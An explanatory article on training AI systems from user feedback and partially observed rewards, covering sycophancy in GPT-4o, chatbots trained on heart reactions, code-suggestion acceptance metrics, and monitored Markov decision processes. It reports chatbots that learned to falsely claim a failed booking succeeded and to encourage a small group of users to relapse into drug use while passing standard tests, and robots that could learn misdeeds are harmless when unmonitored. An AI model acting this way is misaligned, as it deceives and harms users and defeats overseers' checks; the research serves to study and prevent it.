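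OpenAI first changed the written instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which reduced the problem within hours, and then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' judgment, and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. It did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings, which it still described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

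### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a controlled test of a similar reward, without the other changes that complicate the GPT-4o case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), they trained three versions of a chatbot, and the training differed only in the weight given to "Love reactions", the heart symbols that users can attach to a response.

Users put a heart on only about one response in a thousand. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the probability of a heart from the conversation. They combined its score with helpfulness and safety rewards learned from the judgments of paid experts. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

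| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

As intended, the training led users to give more hearts. In the version with the largest weight, the rate rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million responses. The safety score and the helpfulness score, which came from the expert-trained reward model, fell at the same time.

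The goodbyes show how a true correlation can become a bad reward. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" received hearts twice as often as the average message. Users gave these hearts because they liked the conversation, but the reward model learned to score farewells highly. The most strongly trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn, for instance when a user kept typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

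The low response rate contributed to this, because the training data counted every answer without a heart as a 0, whether the user disliked it or just didn't react. These errors depended on the type of answer, since hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot. Users also rarely gave hearts to refusals, even when refusing was right. A chatbot could therefore get almost no reward for explaining tax forms better, but get hearts for a more cheerful tone.

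Testing the reward model beforehand did not reveal the problem. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the hearts users gave. But a reward model can predict hearts accurately even if hearts are a poor measure of usefulness. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That relationship might not hold for hearts a chatbot earns by saying goodbye.

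Training directly on users' reactions can avoid the reward model's errors. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommendation system that its developers trained both with users' own signals and with a reward model. In A/B tests, watch time rose by 0.61% with users' signals and 0.54% with the reward model. However, watch time is itself a proxy, and people who watch for longer may later regret it.

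### Judging now or judging later

Users often react before they can know whether the result was good. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, records a suggestion as accepted when the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if they make another edit or don't press Tab within ten seconds. A suggestion that looks right but contains a bug can receive the full reward, and that reward stays in the data even if someone finds the bug a week later.

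Companies can also measure whether programmers keep the code they accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for Copilot, a rival to Cursor Tab, increased the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted characters that programmers kept by 20%. Composer's A/B test also checked whether edits stayed in the code. Code that only looks right is less likely to score well on these later measurements, but waiting for them slows down training and makes it harder to tell which action to credit. If a programmer deletes a function a month later, the suggestion may have been bad, or the project may have changed.

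The reward can also come from a source other than users. For a related Copilot feature that suggests the next edit, GitHub trained the model on grades that a large reasoning model assigned using written criteria. This avoids rewarding suggestions that programmers accept only because they are in a hurry, but it gives up the main advantage of live feedback, because the grading model has to infer what the programmer wanted.

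### When the policy can influence its judge

A chatbot communicates with the person who rates it, so it can raise its reward by changing what that person believes, whereas a robot can't talk an operator into believing that a phone is in its box.

People also tend to reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of answer comparisons collected by Anthropic, an AI company. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Evidence is mixed on whether models are already sycophantic before they train on human preferences, so feedback may strengthen an existing tendency or create a new one.

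Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by another language model. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and after training it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would eventually discover the error, but the rating would already be in the training data.

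In another task, users described harmful temptations, such as returning to drug use. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of them likely to reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 50 conversations would include, on average, one with such a user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

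Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that a second language model flagged as harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination, which the second model was less likely to flag.

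Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward some harmful answers, so the experiments don't measure how often real people would. They show that a small group of users with exploitable reactions can be enough for a policy to learn such answers, and that an average over all users can hide this. Collecting millions of ratings makes that average more precise but also gives the policy more data for learning which users to treat differently.

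### Rewards from a model's own answers

A language model can also generate a reward without users or labels. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated its most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the competition questions themselves, but without seeing the answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

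At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly earned 0. But when the majority answer is wrong, only wrong answers earn a reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how training can then make a common mistake more frequent.

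Collecting more answers doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model chooses the right one 40% of the time. The majority of five attempts is right about 32% of the time, but the majority of 65 attempts is right only about 5% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra attempts make the vote more stable without correcting a mistaken majority. Even a nearly unanimous vote can be wrong, and the votes alone generally can't reveal the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes checking the answers with outside tools, which works for questions that a tool can check.

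## When it pays to ask for a reward: a formal model

Tools, operators and users can score some of what a deployed policy does, but rarely all of it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation mathematically. In the paper's example, a household robot gets its rewards from the owner and from sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it may receive no negative reward, even though the spill is just as bad as when the owner is home.

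The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor, a second process that determines whether the agent sees its reward.

| Symbol | Name | Example for the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| rᵉ | Environment reward | How good or bad the robot's action really was |
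| sᵐ | Monitor state | Whether the owner is at home |
| aᵐ | Monitor action | Asking the owner to look |
| rᵐ | Monitor reward | A small cost for interrupting the owner |
| r̂ᵉ | Observed value | The owner's score, or ⊥ if there is none |

The symbol ⊥ means "unobservable". At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a monitor action, and it tries to maximise the average of

(rᵉ₀ + rᵐ₀) + γ(rᵉ₁ + rᵐ₁) + γ²(rᵉ₂ + rᵐ₂) + …

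The sum includes the true reward rᵉ even at steps where the agent saw only ⊥. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who scores an agent and then leaves. The agent no longer sees its score, but the task is unchanged, because the supervisor would still give the same scores if present.

In this model, the environment reward doesn't depend on the monitor. A robot that received −1 for spilling water in front of the owner can therefore count the same spill as −1 when the owner is out. Without this separation, the robot might learn that spills are harmless when nobody is home, or that disabling a sensor prevents bad rewards.

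A hidden reward differs from a sparse one, whose zeros are correct scores. The symbol ⊥ gives no information about the score, which could be +1 or −10. A hidden reward also differs from partial observability, in which the agent can't fully observe its situation, as when the arm blocks the camera's view of the cube. The household robot may see the puddle clearly and still not know how bad it is.

Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling ⊥ on a grid of nine squares. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 10 on certain squares. It could ask to see its reward at any step, which subtracted 0.2. An agent that treated ⊥ as 0 didn't avoid the penalty squares, because crossing them without asking appeared to carry no penalty. An agent that discarded every step with a hidden reward learned to ask at every step, because it had no estimates for moving without asking. The best policy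 avoids the penalties and never asks. One way to find it was to keep a reward model, here a table of the average reward seen for each action in each square, and use it whenever the reward was hidden.

### Solvable and hopeless cases

A reward model can fill in a hidden reward only if the agent sees that reward at some other time. Two tasks are indistinguishable if they would produce the same observations, with the same probabilities, whatever the agent did. A task is solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every task indistinguishable from it. A task is hopeless if every reward is always hidden, because any set of rewards would then fit what the agent sees.

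In this sense, a real table without rewards is hopeless for an arm that has to learn its task there. Hansen and colleagues' arm could still improve because it had already learned the task in the simulator.

Parisi and colleagues proved that Q-learning with a reward model eventually finds the best policy in any finite task if the agent can keep returning to every situation, sees each reward at least some of the time, and sees only true rewards.

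In many tasks, an agent can't learn which policy is best but can still learn that some are better than others. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which may be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can't find out which by practicing, so it can't learn the best policy, but it can learn that gold is better than a snake.

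When some rewards can never be observed, an agent can use a minimax objective, which means choosing the policy that does best under the worst rewards that fit its observations. If the agent can either take gold or go left, where it never observes the reward, it takes the gold, even if there is treasure on the left. A household robot following this rule would avoid actions whose results nobody ever scores, which would make it safer but possibly less useful.

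### A button, two coins and an optimistic explorer

Even in a solvable task, the agent has to find out how to make the rewards visible. A common exploration method, optimism, gives every untried action a high estimated value. The agent tries the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than estimated, the estimate falls and the agent tries something else.

In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show how this fails. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can't learn this unless it pushes the button at least once.

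Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and is one move to the left, the large coin is worth 1 and is four moves to the right, and γ is 0.9. If the agent starts with an estimate of 10 for both coins, going left seems to be worth 10 and going right 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3. The agent takes the left coin and sees ⊥, so its estimate stays at 10 and it goes left again. Pushing the button never looks worthwhile, because it carries a penalty and the agent already expects a high reward without it. The true values are 0.1 for going left and 0.73 for going right.

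A deployed robot could get stuck in a similar way if it had to carry each finished item to an inspection camera. The trip takes time and doesn't improve the item, so a policy that only maximizes estimated reward may never take the item there.

Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploration from the estimated rewards. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, picks the least-tried combination as its target, and calculates

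β = log t / n

where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times it has tried the target. If β is above a set threshold, the agent goes to the target. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q estimate. With a threshold of 1, after 1,000 steps the agent explores until it has tried everything at least seven times. After a million steps, the requirement has risen only to 14, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

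To reach its targets, the agent learns a separate set of estimates from an artificial reward of 1 for arriving at the target. It can always observe this reward because it observes its own location. Pushing the button is one of the things it has to try, so it eventually does so and observes the rewards for the coins.

Parisi and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy in the long run, under conditions like those for Q-learning with a reward model. They tested it on small grid tasks with five kinds of monitor. One hid half of all non-zero rewards at random, and the others required the agent to accept a penalty, push a button, find an available expert or carry out a sequence of penalized actions. Only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every task and monitor. Optimism worked very well when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable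 results, but it settled on worse policies when rewards were merely hidden at random.

### Searching for rewards and assuming the worst

Exploring everything equally wastes time on rewards that the agent can never see. Kazemipour and colleagues' method, Monitored MBIE-EB, learns a model of both the environment and the monitor and alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent looks for rewards it has not yet seen. In "optimize" episodes, it assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it has never seen and otherwise favours actions it has tried less often. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

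Each kind of episode makes up for a weakness in the other. An agent that always assumed the worst would avoid an unfamiliar action before finding out whether its reward was observable. If it instead tried to observe a reward in every episode, it would keep returning to places where it never could.

The method comes with the first limit on how long learning can take in such tasks. With high probability, the policy is within ε of the minimax objective at all but a finite number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number grows in proportion to

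|S| |A| H / [ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, including those of the monitor, and H is the maximum episode length. The last symbol, ρ (rho), is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows a reward one time in 20, the limit is 20 times as high as if it always did. Kazemipour and colleagues also show, for a simpler problem, that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

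The formula is a poor guide to actual training times. With γ = 0.99, the term (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies the limit by ten billion. The researchers also replaced the proof's settings with ones they tuned by hand for each task.

In the experiments, an agent had to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake and several squares with a hidden penalty of 10. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid these squares, but the count-based method from 2024 kept entering them. The new method still found the minimax policy when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, though it took much longer. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps by 30% on average. The new method did better than the older one in 43 of 48 test settings and about equally well in the other five.

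People who deploy an agent can often tell it how the monitor works. A company knows which rooms have cameras and when its inspectors work, so its robot doesn't have to learn this by trial and error.

### Predicting the rewards nobody sees

Both exploration methods rely on counting every situation, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table of average rewards with a neural network. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a 10 by 10 grid, a simple task that still has more than 10¹⁸ possible situations. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for watering an empty square or asking to see the reward.

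The network learned from the rewards that the robot took a penalty to see, and predicted the others. The robot soon stopped asking for rewards and still watered the plants well. Two other versions, one that treated missing rewards as 0 and one that ignored them, kept taking the penalty to see at least some of their rewards.

Such a network can also predict rewards where the robot never sees them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report nearly optimal policies in tasks that are formally unsolvable. The tasks are unsolvable in theory because the theory treats every situation as unrelated to the others, so a hidden reward could have any value. The network relies on similar situations having similar rewards, and its predictions are useful when they do.

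The predicted reward isn't always right, and the robot can't tell from unmonitored situations when it is wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that the network sometimes extended rewards to situations where they didn't apply, which led to bad behaviour. For example, a robot that learned to water houseplants in a monitored room might also water plastic ones in a room without sensors. The reward predictor in Wang, Fang and Hager's simulated tests had the same weakness when the background changed too much.

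The proposed remedy is to sample N reward models and train the policy on the average reward from the k models under which it does worst. Suppose eight of ten models predict a reward of +1 for watering an unfamiliar object and two predict −1. The average of all ten is +0.6, which favours watering. With k = 2, the average is −1, so the robot leaves the object alone. This works only if the models disagree. If all ten learned from the same houseplants and wrongly predict a reward for watering plastic ones, the robot will still water plastic plants.

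### When a query repays its cost

A deployed agent also has to decide whether seeing a reward is worth the cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees a reward only if it pays a fixed query cost c, and that tries to maximise its total reward minus its total query costs. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) points out that constructing rewards takes significant human labour, which the usual formulation of reinforcement learning leaves out.

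Suppose a robot has a way of doing a job that always earns a reward of 0.6. A new way either always earns 1 or always earns 0, with equal odds. The robot will do the job N more times. If it never tries the new way, it earns 0.6N in total.

If it tries the new way once and pays to see the result, there are two possibilities. Half the time the new way is better, and the robot earns N by using it from then on. Otherwise it earns 0 the first time and 0.6(N − 1) by going back to the old way. The average, minus the cost of the query, is

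0.5N + 0.5 × 0.6(N − 1) − c = 0.8N − 0.3 − c

This exceeds 0.6N by

0.2N − 0.3 − c

At c = 5, a query uses up the value of five perfect results, and it is worthwhile if the robot will do the job at least 27 more times. This minimum, N, rises to 102 at c = 20 and falls to 2 with a free automatic check.

If the robot tried the new way without asking for the reward, it would earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.6, and it would learn nothing about the new way's reward. Exploration is worthwhile here only if the robot also asks for the reward.

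One query is enough in this example because the rewards never vary. When results vary, a single query can look worthless even if several would be useful. Suppose the new way succeeds either 70% or 40% of the time, with equal probability, so its estimated success rate is 55%. One observed success raises the estimate to 59%, which is still below the old way's 60%, so the robot wouldn't change its behaviour. A second success raises it to 63%, which is enough for the robot to switch, but an agent that considers only the next query would never ask for the first.

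Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change its current choice, and queries the reward only if their total cost is low enough compared with the expected loss from settling on that choice. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different query costs.

For repeated choices among a fixed set of actions, the paper shows that the best strategy is to ask for the reward for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it will be even less worthwhile later, because an agent that doesn't ask learns nothing new and has fewer choices left in which to use the answer.

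Some rewards are never worth requesting, because they can't affect a decision. If a delivery robot has to cross the same lobby on every route, a score for crossing it won't help the robot choose between routes. In a simulated corridor that branches only at the end, methods that estimated the value of seeing each reward did better because they didn't request rewards before the branch. In a simpler chain of squares, the same methods requested rewards too often and did worse than methods that tried to choose one suitable number of requests for all squares.

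### Many robots and changing environments

For a fleet that shares one policy, N is the total number of times its robots will do the job. If a query costs 5, a single robot that does the job once a day needs almost four weeks to make up that cost, while a fleet of 27 such robots needs one day.

N counts only the uses before the environment changes enough to make the answer out of date. Suppose each of 96 robots does the job 20 times before new packaging arrives. If one query serves all of them, N is 1,920 and the average gain is about 379. If every site is different and needs its own query, N is only 20 for each and each query loses 1.3 on average, so the fleet is better off keeping its old method.

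The advice to stop asking for rewards permanently assumes that the rewards stay the same. If they change, the company has to collect the information again, so a deployed system still needs occasional outcome labels to detect changes.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The guarantees assume accurate labels, but the drop test misses some small objects, and people sometimes rate flattering answers above useful ones. Even accurate labels can bias the estimated reward if people report some results more often than others. Suppose a robot succeeds nine times in ten, and its owner reports every failure but only one success in nine. The robot then receives as many reports of failure as of success, so a table of average observed rewards would put its success rate at 50% instead of 90%.

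Query costs are rarely fixed or known in advance. An operator beside the robot can label a result in seconds, while calling someone to the site may take an hour. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping a person on call is costly, and suggest that the query cost could depend on the situation. They also assume that the agent sees a reward immediately and can ask only about its current action. These assumptions fail when a glued joint has to set before anyone can test it, or when a programmer finds a bug a week later. A company seldom knows N, because it can't predict when the environment will change.

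The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which is harmless on a grid but could wreck a car. In the example with two ways of doing a job, a bad trial loses only the 0.6 that the robot would otherwise have earned. If it also destroys something worth 50, the average gain falls by 25, and a query with c = 5 is worthwhile only when N is at least 152, instead of 27. If a trial might cause a fatal crash, no realistic number of later uses would justify it.

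Choosing when the robot explores can reduce this danger. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the household robot could try new actions when the owner is home and act cautiously when it is alone. The owner can then score the result and may be able to stop the robot before it does damage.
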